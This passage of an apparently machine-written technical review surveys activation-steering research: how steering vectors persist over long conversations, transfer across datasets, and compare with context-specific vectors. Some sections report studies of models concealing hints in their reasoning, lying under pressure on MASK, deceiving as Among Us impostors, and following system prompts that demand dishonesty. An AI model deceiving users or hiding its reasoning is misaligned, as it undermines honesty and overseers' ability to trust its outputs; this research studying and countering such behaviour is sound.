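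Neither assumption matched the activity of the two language models they examined. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activity grew steadily through a text, and the previous 500 tokens predicted up to 80 per cent of the variance at a token. They propose splitting each vector into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new. In dialogues, the predictable part changed smoothly as the conversation went on.

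Lampinen and colleagues cite the work by Lubana and colleagues to support their warning against assuming that directions have fixed meanings, but the two findings are different. Activity can become richer and more predictable while every direction keeps its meaning. Lubana and colleagues' work gives a reason to expect that conditions late in a long prompt will differ from those in the short prompt a vector came from, but it does not show that the vector's effect will reverse.

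### Context and steering as updates to one belief

A more optimistic account predicts that the effect of an injection will stay the same as the context grows. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, for example that it should answer as a narcissist or as its usual self. Each example in the prompt is evidence for one of them, and steering changes how likely the model considered it beforehand. The two influences add up:

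log odds = aα + b + γNᵏ

The log odds are 0 when both hypotheses are equally likely. N is the number of examples, α is the steering strength, and b is the model's initial leaning. The constants a and γ set the size of each influence, and k is less than 1 because later examples add less.

With invented values of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, and no steering, the log odds reach 0 when √N = 6, so the persona takes over after 36 examples. Steering with α = 1 lowers this to 16 examples (√N = 4), and α = −1 raises it to 64 (√N = 8). Near the crossover, a slight change in steering or context can cause a sudden change in behaviour.

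The researchers fitted this formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five personas, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. But the formula holds only for moderate strengths, and steering had no clear effect in some other models.

Under this formula, context can hide a vector's effect but can't reverse it. With many examples, the persona's answers are already almost certain, so steering has little left to change, but a stays positive. The chakras result breaks this rule, because a would have to become negative during the conversation. The rule may hold only when the context consists of more examples of the behaviour being steered, as in the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues. They also fitted the formula to average behaviour, so they could have missed reversals on particular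 questions.

One of their additional experiments used something closer to a task direction. The model had to label the sentiment of sentences from financial news, but the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" were swapped, so it had to learn the new mapping from the examples. Steering and examples combined in a similar way there. This suggests that a direction for a small task can keep its effect as a prompt grows, at least while everything in the prompt is about that task.

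## Steering trials on new material and over many turns

The direction that reversed after the chakras conversation was injected only once, at the end of a script. Other researchers have added one fixed vector throughout conversations, or taken a vector from one dataset and applied it to another.

Nearly all of these trials use behaviour directions, such as honesty, a writing style or a professional role. Tests of task directions have been narrower. Todd and colleagues injected function vectors into bare prompts, mislabelled examples and ordinary sentences, and Li and colleagues tracked task vectors through prompts with up to 32 question-and-answer pairs. Nobody seems to have injected an antonym vector in every turn of a long conversation, or even in its twentieth turn. The behaviour trials are easier to pass, because a steered style only has to keep appearing, but they show what could go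 wrong in such an experiment.

### Steering models to mention a hint

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. Models often choose the hinted option without mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. The team made a mean-difference vector from reasoning that mentioned the hint and reasoning that didn't, and added it at every token the model generated.

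They tested Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters and Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion. The questions came from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. With the professor hint and a vector from the same dataset, the share of answers that mentioned the hint rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA.

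The researchers then swapped vectors between datasets. Across the three models, a borrowed vector's effect on a new dataset correlated strongly with the effect of that dataset's own vector (0.97), but only weakly with the borrowed vector's effect on its original dataset (0.22). Swapping vectors between four kinds of hint on GPQA gave similar correlations (0.87 and 0.11). In Qwen, vectors from MMLU and BBH did almost nothing on those datasets but had a small effect on GPQA.

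These correlations are inflated because both effects come from the same test questions and unsteered answers. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlation fell to 0.75 for datasets and 0.41 for hints, although some of the drop comes from the smaller samples. The dataset result also probably depends heavily on MMLU in the largest model, the only large effect in the comparison. The team also chose the layer separately for each vector, so the layer and the dataset changed together.

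Steering worked better on MMLU than on GPQA, even though MMLU left less room for improvement. The largest model already mentioned the professor hint in 62 per cent of its MMLU answers, and steering raised this to 89 per cent. On GPQA, averaged over the four hints, the rise was only from 47 to 54 per cent. The small net gains on GPQA also combined larger changes in opposite directions. With the professor hint, steering added a mention of the hint to 22 per cent of the answers and removed it from 16 per cent.

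Here too, similarity between vectors was a poor guide to whether they would transfer. In the largest model, three of the four hint vectors had cos similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. The BBH vector worked on other datasets even though it was not similar to their vectors.

### From short questions to summaries and emails

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested steering vectors for 36 writing preferences, from formal tone to rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made the vectors from answers to short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?" and tuned the layer and strength on questions of the same kind. They then applied the vectors while the models wrote 125 summaries and 100 emails based on news stories, forum posts, research papers and other documents.

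Some preferences were hard to steer even on the short questions. Bullet points, formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest in both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and the third person were among the hardest. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the easy ones resemble how models usually write and affect the whole text, whereas rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines.

Many preferences became much weaker in the new tasks, especially in summaries. The researchers suggest this is because summaries are usually impersonal, so a personal style is less natural there. The evidence for this is mixed. The two preferences that transferred badly in both models were section headers, which are not out of place in a summary, and second-person narrative, which the researchers tested in emails, where "you" is common.

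The benchmark also assigns different preferences to summaries and emails. Summaries get rhyme, screenplay format and onomatopoeia, while emails get formal tone and long sentences, so summaries may have done worse because their preferences were harder. One model scored the short answers and another scored the longer texts on a different scale, so some of the apparent loss could come from differences in scoring. Tweet style became much stronger in the new task, but it had been among the weakest on short questions and had little room to get weaker.

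### One honesty direction in several settings

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) had more success with a direction for honesty. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has to report its own failure, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. They took the direction from a linear classifier trained on honest and dishonest answers.

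As well as adding the vector at a fixed strength, they tried two methods that change only the tokens with a low score along it. If v is the direction with length 1, a token's score is ρ = h · v. Both methods leave the token alone when ρ is above a threshold m. Below the threshold, one method raises the score to a fixed target. The other, which they call mirroring, uses

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

With m = 4, ρ = 1 and α = 1, the steering adds 6v and raises the score to 7, which is as far above the threshold as the score was below it before. A token that starts just under the threshold hardly changes.

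Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, steering raised the share of honest answers from 54 per cent to between 76 and 81 per cent, depending on the method. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on risky financial data, which lowered its honesty on MASK to 46 per cent. Steering this copy with the direction from the original model raised its honesty to 75 per cent with mirroring and 79 per cent with the fixed target, so the direction still worked after the weights had changed.

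They also steered the impostors in *Among Us*, a game where impostors lie to the rest of the crew. The crew's win rate rose from 49 per cent to 80 with mirroring and 95 with the fixed target. The impostors may have played worse under the fixed target, which cut this model's MMLU accuracy from 82 to 66 per cent. Mirroring lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, so the 80 per cent figure is better evidence that steering made the impostors more honest. Herbster and colleagues nevertheless attribute both increases to honesty, because they consider both methods harmless to the model's abilities.

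### How steering feeds back into later turns

A conversation adds a complication that a new dataset doesn't, because the model reads its own steered replies. This can happen in two ways.

Language models save time by storing the vectors that attention heads read from earlier tokens, in a KV cache. If software adds a steering vector to a token at layer 15, the later layers compute that token's cached vectors from the altered residual stream. The next token gets its own injection and also attends to the altered tokens before it. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that repeated injections can amplify one another in this way, and proposes editing the cache just once, after the model has processed the prompt.

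The text of earlier replies also affects later ones. Three replies full of references to islands would serve as examples for the next reply, even if the software recomputed the cache without the vector. This feedback could keep a behaviour going after the vector has stopped contributing much, or push the model into repetition.

The damage may depend on how often the software injects the vector. *VERS* (2026) reports a test in which a vector that suppresses expressions of doubt was added only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times in an answer. Steering removed 99 to 100 per cent of the detected doubt at every position up to the fiftieth paragraph, and the text became less repetitive as it went on. A random vector of the same length had little effect. The test covered steering within one long answer rather than across a conversation, but it shows that many altered states can remain in the cache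 without ruining the text.

### Twenty turns about one concept

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested whether a cleaner vector would last longer. A plain difference between average activities can include incidental features, such as the topics of the examples. Their method starts from the difference between the target concept's average, μ(t), and the mean of all the concepts' averages, μ(G). It then keeps only the part that lies in directions where the target concept varies more than the others do:

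v = P(μ(t) − μ(G))

Here P is the projection onto those directions. To test it, they chose about 90 per cent of the training examples from one group of topics. The unprojected vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction for that topic, and the projected vector had a cosine of 0.07.

The long trial used Qwen3-8B and five concepts, including islands, textures and mathematical operations. Each method produced 30 conversations of 20 replies. The user's follow-up messages were the same in every conversation and referred back to earlier replies. The team chose the steering strength using the first reply and then kept it fixed. Another language model judged whether each reply included the concept and was at least somewhat fluent. The table compares the averages for the first three and last three turns.

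| Method | Includes the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT (rescales and shifts activity) | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Plain difference vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

The last column combines two kinds of failure. The plain vector still introduced the concept as well at the end of the 20 turns as at the beginning, but the replies had fallen into repetitive loops. With the system prompt, the model stayed fluent but gradually stopped mentioning the concept.

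Feedback may explain some of this persistence. A conversation that starts with islands and keeps referring back to them will probably stay on islands. A useful control would be to stop injecting the vector after the first few replies and recompute the cache without it. If the concept still appeared in later replies, the later injections would explain little of its persistence.

After the first turn, the judge also no longer checked whether a reply was relevant to the user's message, so a model that wrote fluently about islands whatever the user asked would get full marks. With only 30 conversations per method, the projected vector's final lead of 9 points over the system prompt could be due to chance.

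### Thirty turns in a role

Persistence seems worse for professional roles. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) made vectors for six roles, including a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law. Each vector was the model's activity under a role prompt minus its activity on the same questions under its default prompt. They injected the vectors into Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and counted an answer as a success if it was coherent and fully in role.

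In single answers, the vector alone raised Qwen's success rate by up to 23 points and at best matched a role prompt. In Llama, it added at most 7 points and did about 20 points worse than the prompt. Llama's vectors for the same role had cosines above 0.9 across repeated runs, so a direction can be highly reproducible and still have little effect when injected.

In 30-turn conversations with Qwen, the role faded about as quickly with the vector as with a prompt. Using both made the role stronger at first, but the advantage disappeared. In Llama, the role was weaker throughout with the vector alone than with the prompt. With both, it faded at the same rate as with the prompt alone. It was stronger in just the last five turns, and the researchers consider that difference only suggestive.

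The role faded even though the software was still adding the vector at every generated token, so constant injection does not guarantee a constant effect. One possible reason is that replies only partly in role accumulate in the context and make the model more likely to return to its usual voice. References to islands are easier to sustain because they need only vocabulary, whereas a lawyer's outlook has to show in how the model handles each new question.

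Instructions fade over longer conversations too. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) prompted models in the first turn to strongly express or reject benevolence, then asked them 100 questions in random order. Both attitudes drifted towards neutral, and the rejection faded slightly faster. A steering vector can therefore be useful without being perfectly stable, but in the role trials it was no more stable than the prompt.

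### Steering against a hostile prompt

Herbster and colleagues tested their methods over several turns in a harder setting, where a system prompt instructed Llama 3.3 70B to be dishonest or dismissive. In 20 five-turn conversations about honesty, a simulated user asked about a different part of a concealed failure each turn. In 40 ten-turn conversations about compassion, the user was in distress.

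All three methods kept the model honest or compassionate throughout. As in the 20-turn trial, they differed in text quality. With fixed-strength steering towards compassion, coherence declined, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4 to 18 per cent. Mirroring caused the least repetition, and the fixed target was in between. Some of mirroring's advantage may come from weaker steering, since it also had the smallest effects in single-turn tests. In those tests, it raised honesty from 24 to 62 on a 100-point scale, while fixed-strength steering raised it to 75.

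The researchers injected the vector into the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies. In single-turn tests, fixed-strength steering of the generated tokens alone gave an honesty score of only 38, so much of the effect seems to come from changing how the model processes the hostile prompt. Steering only the replies, as the role experiment did, could make a direction look weaker than it is.

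### Recomputing the direction at every token

A fixed vector can't adjust as a conversation moves on. *DIAL* (2026) replaces it with a small trained network that reads a written instruction, such as "Write like Shakespeare", and computes a new direction and threshold at each token. If the token's score is below the threshold, the network raises it to the threshold, as activation capping does, and then a further step adjusts the length of the resulting vector. The network is trained to match how the model would respond if the instruction were in its prompt, at several levels of emphasis.

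The network also takes the 16 most recent edited states as input, so its output can depend on what the model has just written. But each of its training examples pairs one request with one instruction, so a conversation of many turns would be unlike its training data.

The role vectors also came from single exchanges, which might be one reason the roles faded. Researchers could test this by comparing a vector taken from the middle of long conversations with one taken from single prompts, at the same steering strength.

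### Directions for conversational moves

Directions for conversational moves are closer to task directions than directions for honesty or style are, because the right wording of a move depends on what the other speaker has just said. In *LATENT-IM*, Avsian, Dokme and colleagues (2026) studied five moves in models that process speech: acknowledging, checking, explaining, querying and replying. They used MapTask, a collection of conversations in which one person describes a route and the other draws it on a slightly different map. For example, "Roman baths? I don't have any Roman baths" is a query.

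For each of the five moves, the researchers recorded how the residual stream changed between the last token before a response and the response's first token. They then found the direction that best separated that move from the other four. They used the same directions, without recomputing them, in two other collections: FindTask, where people and a robotic helper look for objects, and CReST, where a director guides a searcher through a building. The table shows how often the model made the intended move, as a percentage.

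| Model | MapTask | FindTask | CReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 29 → 41 | 30 → 53 | 43 → 63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 31 → 67 | 24 → 56 | 40 → 67 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 41 → 65 | 30 → 51 | 44 → 78 |

The average gain was 24 points on MapTask, 25 on FindTask and 27 on CReST, so the directions worked at least as well on new dialogues. However, in all three collections one person gives instructions and another follows them, so the transfer was between similar conversations.

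Steering worked for some dialogue moves but not others. In Qwen2.5-Omni on MapTask, the query direction raised the share of queries from 5 to 96 per cent, and the explain direction raised the share of explanations from 7 to 70 per cent. The reply direction rarely produced replies, apparently because it overlapped with the acknowledge direction. Avsian and colleagues therefore left it out of their complete system.

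They also found a direction for ending a turn. On 250 test contexts, responses averaged 25 words without steering and between 10 and 71 words with it, depending on the direction's strength. This direction could interfere with the others. Using it to shorten explanations cut the explain direction's success rate from 76 to 28 per cent.

The test covers many points in many conversations, but the model writes only one reply at each, after a history written by people. The test therefore didn't examine whether the directions still work when the history includes the model's own steered replies. The scoring model checked only what kind of move each reply made, so a pointless query would count as much as a helpful one. The scoring model agreed with the majority of human judges on 74 per cent of generated replies.

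In *Asking Forever*, Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026) steered repeated replies with a set of vectors, one for each layer, that made models keep asking clarifying questions. The same set worked on every query, for both general requests and maths problems, although its training conversations all began with general requests. In four models with 3 to 22 billion parameters, steering lengthened conversations with a simulated user from about one reply to an average of 7 to 10.

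The training conversations were ten turns long, which may have helped the vectors work in later turns. The models' earlier questions may also have made another question a natural continuation. Asking for clarification suits almost any topic, which makes it easier to sustain than most tasks.

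## Comparisons of fixed and context-specific directions

Most results so far are averages over many inputs, which can hide inputs on which a vector does harm. In the experiment on hints, for example, steering made some answers mention the hint and stopped others from mentioning it. One possible remedy is to compute a new vector for each input, and methods that do this often beat a plain averaged vector. However, much of their advantage may come from training rather than from adapting to the input, and in some direct comparisons a fixed vector did as well or better.

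### Inputs that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first large-scale study to measure this for individual inputs. It used 40 datasets, mostly of questions about a persona or attitude, with two answer options, (A) and (B), only one of which matched the trait. For each dataset, the researchers averaged the residual stream at the answer letter for matching answers and subtracted the average for non-matching answers. They then added this mean-difference vector to the model's activations on new questions from the same dataset.

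They scored each question by

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before it becomes a probability. They measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. If m rises from −1 to 2 over that range, the slope is 1 and steering works as intended. If the slope is negative, the vector pushes that question the wrong way.

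The slopes varied widely in both models tested, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. On several datasets, the vector shifted the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions, about as often as a vector unrelated to the trait would. The measure includes even tiny shifts, so this doesn't mean that half of the answers changed.

Part of the variation came from the answer letters. Suppose a vector raises m by 1.2 when the matching answer is (B) and lowers it by 0.8 when the matching answer is (A). The average effect is +0.2, but the vector lowers m on half of the questions. Tan and colleagues found such biases towards (B) in some datasets and (A) in others, and a more general bias towards "Yes" over "No". They had balanced the letters in the training data, so an unequal mix can't explain the bias. These biases accounted for much of the variation in some datasets and little of it in others. Antonym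 prompts have no answer letters, but the multiple-choice function vectors that promoted an opening bracket had a similar problem.

The vectors transferred fairly well when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were mostly easy to steer with the new ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Transfer tended to be worse when the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, although this relationship was weak. Worse transfer in these cases is a drawback because people usually steer a model to make it do something it would not otherwise do.

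### Agreement between examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 36 similar datasets, again with Llama 2 7B. About a third of inputs moved the wrong way, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent by dataset. They examined the separate differences that go into the average:

d(i) = h(question i with matching answer) − h(question i with other answer)

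The steering vector v is the mean of these differences. It approximates each of them well when they point in similar directions, but much of each one cancels out when they don't.

A short calculation shows how much they cancel. Suppose there are n differences, each with length 1, and the average cosine similarity between pairs of them is c. Then

|v|² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c

For large n, the length of v is therefore close to √c. This length is also the average cosine between v and the individual differences. If c is 0.8, the length is about 0.89 and a typical difference is about 27 degrees from v. If c is 0.1, the length is about 0.32 and the typical angle is about 72 degrees, so v is a poor approximation of the direction for any one input.

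Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also reports the ratio of the average length of the individual differences to the length of v, which would be 1 if every difference were identical. The ratio was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If the differences all had equal lengths, these ratios would correspond to average pairwise cosines of about 0.25 and less than 0.06. So a fixed vector can work reasonably well even when the individual differences point in only loosely similar directions.

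Cancellation also shortens v, and a shorter vector has a weaker effect at the same steering strength. Vector length may therefore explain some of the link between agreement and effect size, and a higher strength could compensate for it. The share of inputs that move the wrong way should depend less on length, so its correlation with agreement is better evidence.

High agreement among the differences helps to predict which behaviours one type of extraction prompt will steer well, but it doesn't show which type is best. In a comparison of seven types, adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree much more. With some of these prompts, ten pairs were enough to produce nearly the same vector as 500. Yet the resulting vectors steered no better overall. The differences may have agreed because of the added text rather than the trait.

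The best argument for adapting to the input also comes from the seven recipes. Their vectors had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 but similar average effects, and they mostly succeeded on the same datasets. Their effects on individual questions were much less correlated, and some correlations were negative. Two vectors with the same average score can therefore help different inputs, and a method that picked the right one for each input could do better than either.

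### Gates, rescaling and generated vectors

The methods here vary the injected vector from one input to the next, rather than within a single answer, as happens when several vectors are injected at once or a new one is injected at each subtask boundary. They do this in four main ways.

The most direct way to get a context-specific direction is to compute it from the input itself. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaVA-v1.5, a model that accepts images and text. They made two versions of each input, one with a desirable continuation appended and one with an undesirable continuation, and subtracted the residual stream at the end of the second from that of the first. For a request about an illegal activity, the desirable continuation treated the request as harmful. For a question about health, law or finance, it recommended an expert. A single vector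 averaged over all inputs would mix these two behaviours.

This version requires knowing the right continuation for each input, so the researchers train a small network to predict the vector from the input's residual stream. They report that the predicted vectors improve safety and reduce false statements about images more than a fixed average does. But the safety test had only two broad kinds of desirable response, so a rule for choosing between two fixed vectors might have done nearly as well.

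*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) keeps the steering direction fixed and uses context only to decide when to apply it. An ordinary refusal vector makes a model refuse everything. The conditional method adds a second vector, c, which represents a kind of prompt, and applies the refusal vector only when the model's activations are similar enough to c. The paper reports that the results are highly sensitive to the similarity threshold and other settings. The method also can't correct a vector that pushes an input the wrong way, although it could leave that input unsteered if the condition detected it.

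A third approach amplifies activity that the input has already produced. Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, compare activity on right and wrong answers to find the K coordinates that differ most. They mark those coordinates with 1 and the rest with 0 to form a mask, M. On a new input, they use

h′ = h + δ(h ⊙ M)

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and δ sets the strength. With M = (1, 1, 0) and δ = 0.5, the activity (2, −1, 3) becomes (3, −1.5, 3), while (−2, 4, 1) becomes (−3, 6, 1). The first coordinate goes up for one input and down for the other, which a fixed vector can't do. But if a coordinate has the wrong sign to begin with, this method makes it worse.

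The results depend heavily on where the method acts. This table gives Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks and its accuracy at choosing the ending of a short story, both in per cent.

| Method | Where it acts | Average | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| Fixed vectors | Attention heads | 67.7 | 68.5 |
| Rescaling | Attention heads | 70.1 | 79.8 |
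| Fixed vector | Residual stream | 68.4 | 74.7 |
| Rescaling | Residual stream | 66.1 | 56.0 |

Adaptive rescaling scored 2.4 points higher than fixed vectors at the attention heads but 2.3 points lower in the residual stream. A third version, which rescaled neurons inside the layers, averaged 67.2 per cent, also below the better fixed vector. The paper's conclusion that rescaling outperforms fixed vectors therefore depends on the attention-head version.

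The fourth approach uses a second network to generate the vector. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains this network to produce a vector from a written description of the desired behaviour and the internal activity of the model it will steer. After training on thousands of descriptions, the network did better than existing steering methods, even with descriptions it had never seen, and about as well as putting the request in the prompt. DIAL, described earlier, combines a generated direction with a threshold.

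### How an adaptive task vector works

These methods mainly target behaviours, but *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) generates vectors for tasks. It uses GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, to steer a frozen model such as Llama 3 8B.

1. GPT-2 reads the query. The method takes the vector at the last token of its last layer, which has 768 numbers.
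2. A single trained matrix expands this vector into a separate vector, v(ℓ), for each layer of the large model. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so the matrix has about 100 million weights.
3. The large model reads the same query. At each layer, the method adds the matching vector to the stream at the last token: h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + αv(ℓ).
4. The method compares the large model's output with the right answer. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that answer.
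5. Gradient descent adjusts GPT-2 and the matrix to reduce this loss, leaving the large model unchanged.

For example, if the large model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. If the adjustments raise the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. After training, GPT-2 and the matrix stay fixed and generate a vector for each new query, with no worked examples in the prompt.

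Kang and colleagues trained the system on 20 tasks in language understanding, reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and safety, then tested it on those tasks and five new ones. Every prompt began with an instruction for the task. The table shows Llama 3 8B's average accuracy in per cent. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that adds small trained adjustments to a model's weights.

| Method | 20 training tasks | Mathematics among them | Five new tasks |
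|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 31.1 | 14.0 | 39.9 |
| 16 random examples | 55.2 | 26.7 | – |
| 16 examples similar to the query | 53.4 | 29.0 | 56.4 |
| Task vector chosen from a stored library | 43.5 | 19.1 | 45.6 |
| One vector compressed from examples | 43.3 | 17.9 | 38.3 |
| LoRA | 56.0 | – | 52.0 |
| Adaptive task vector | 62.1 | 25.8 | 63.4 |

The adaptive vectors did best overall, but examples similar to the query did better on mathematics. Kang and colleagues suggest that a similar solved problem gives the model a procedure to copy, which their vector may fail to capture. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, scoring 20.8 per cent on mathematics with the adaptive vectors and 24.1 per cent with similar examples.

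Later layers seem to process the adaptive vectors, as they do function vectors, so the vectors probably don't just supply the answer. Injecting them only into the lowest third of Llama's layers still gave an average accuracy of 60.5 per cent, while injecting them only into the top third gave 32.6 per cent, barely better than no vector. However, the vectors were also larger in the lower layers, which may explain some of the difference.

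More seriously, the comparison changes two things at once. The adaptive vectors are trained on right answers, while the library vectors are extracted from the model's own activity. Training alone can have a large effect, since the single trained vector of Yang, Cho and colleagues was more than twice as accurate as an extracted one. Isolating the effect of adapting to the query would require a fixed vector for each task, trained on the same data as the adaptive system, and the comparison doesn't include one. LoRA is a partial substitute because it is also trained, and the adaptive vectors beat it by 6 points on the training tasks and 11 on the new ones. But LoRA changes weights rather than adding a vector, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect either.

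### Separating training from adaptation

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. It compared 23 methods under the same conditions in two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts that the models had to work into their answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for clear expression of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency.

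The table covers 50 concepts and the smaller model, which has 2 billion parameters. The first three columns of numbers show changes from the unsteered model on English prompts. The last column shows how much of the gain in a combined score remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Gain kept in other languages |
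|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, averaged | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |
| Fixed vector, trained | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Trained direction, variable strength, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 82% |
| Trained direction, variable strength, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 57% |
| FLAS, another network-based method | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |

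Training the fixed vector more than doubled its effect on the concept but also did more damage. Letting the strength vary from token to token added little on English prompts, but more of the gain carried over to other languages. HyperSteer increased expression of the concept only slightly more than the trained fixed vector did, but it damaged relevance and fluency much less. On this evidence, adapting to the context may do more to limit side effects than to strengthen the intended effect. The fourth method's large advantage over the third seems to come mainly from injecting at every layer.

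Context-specific vectors can also transfer less well. In languages other than English, FLAS's concept gain fell from 1.06 to 0.47, while the gain from the plain average hardly changed. HyperSteer kept its concept gain but lost about twice as much relevance as it did in English. In both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more than a written prompt also caused more side effects overall.

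### Per-sample and shared vectors in speech models

The most direct comparison of fixed and context-specific vectors comes from models that answer spoken questions. In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to improve step-by-step reasoning without training. They ran each question with and without a short cue to reason in steps, and took the difference between the residual streams at the last token of the prompt. They then injected this difference, either computed for each question or averaged over 100 separate mathematics problems. They made two averaged vectors, one from spoken versions of those problems and one from the written text.

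The table shows percentage accuracy on four sets of spoken mathematics and science questions. The team tuned the strength and the number of layers on separate data.

| Model | Cue only | Per-sample vector | Shared, from speech | Shared, from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | 50.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 57.9 | 59.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 78.5 |
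| Audio Flamingo 3 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 35.9 |

The average gain was 1.9 points for per-sample vectors, 1.4 for shared vectors from speech and 2.5 for shared vectors from text. A shared vector was best in three of the four models, even though the per-sample vectors came from the questions the models had to answer. The differences are small, so the evidence that shared vectors work about as well as per-sample vectors is stronger than the evidence that they work better.

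Averaging probably helps by cancelling the incidental features of single questions, which are otherwise mixed with the change that the cue is meant to cause. In Voxtral, accuracy with per-sample vectors peaked at a low strength and fell quickly as the strength rose, while the shared vectors were more stable. Braun describes the opposite risk, that averaging can cancel information that a particular input needs.

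### Moving an operation between symbol systems

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested whether a per-input difference could carry an operation from one set of symbols to another. The sets were the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p and four-digit binary strings. The operations were finding the next item, the previous item and the mirror image, which pairs the first item with the last. Each set wraps around, so the item after 15 is 0.

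In one example, Shan runs Qwen2.5-7B on the number 3 twice, first with an instruction to give the previous item and then with an instruction to give the next item. Shan subtracts the second run's residual stream from the first's and adds the difference while the model is finding the letter after "i". The correct answer is "j", but if the difference encodes the operation, adding it should shift the model's answer towards "h", the letter before "i".

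Shan chose 36 combinations of wording, symbol sets and operations in advance and tested them on two separate splits of the data. Only one combination, the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, passed on both splits. To be tested for transfer, a combination first had to use operations that the model performed reliably on both sets of symbols. Only 12 combinations met that requirement on the first split and 6 on the second, so the result doesn't show that the other 35 failed to transfer.

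For the successful combination, the injection closed 55 per cent of the gap between the model's normal preference for "j" and its preference for "h" when asked for the previous letter. Random vectors of the same length closed about 3 per cent. A difference vector for the wrong operation closed 29 per cent, so roughly half of the effect was not specific to the operation.

Shan didn't compare the per-input differences with their average, but the average might have worked too. The difference came from the number 3, while the letter "i" corresponds to 8, so any part of the difference specific to 3 should have been of little use. Whatever transferred was probably common to several inputs, and averaging tends to preserve what inputs have in common.

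### What a context-specific vector costs

A shared vector requires extra computation only once, while a vector computed from the input requires it every time. The per-sample method for speech, for example, needs two additional passes over each prompt. This can still be worthwhile, since the method beat majority voting in three of the four models, and voting requires generating three full answers.

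A trained network avoids most of that work but needs data in advance. Parekh and colleagues used 80 per cent of 1,531 safety queries, each with a suitable pair of continuations. Kang and colleagues needed correct answers for 20 tasks. In the Gemma comparison, the plain average achieved much of its full effect with only a few examples, while FLAS and the method with variable strength at every layer needed more to approach theirs.

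The extra flexibility can also lead to overfitting. A constant shift is a single learned direction, but a network can learn a different shift for each kind of training input and then respond badly to unfamiliar inputs. FLAS's losses in other languages might be an example. None of these comparisons covers a long conversation.

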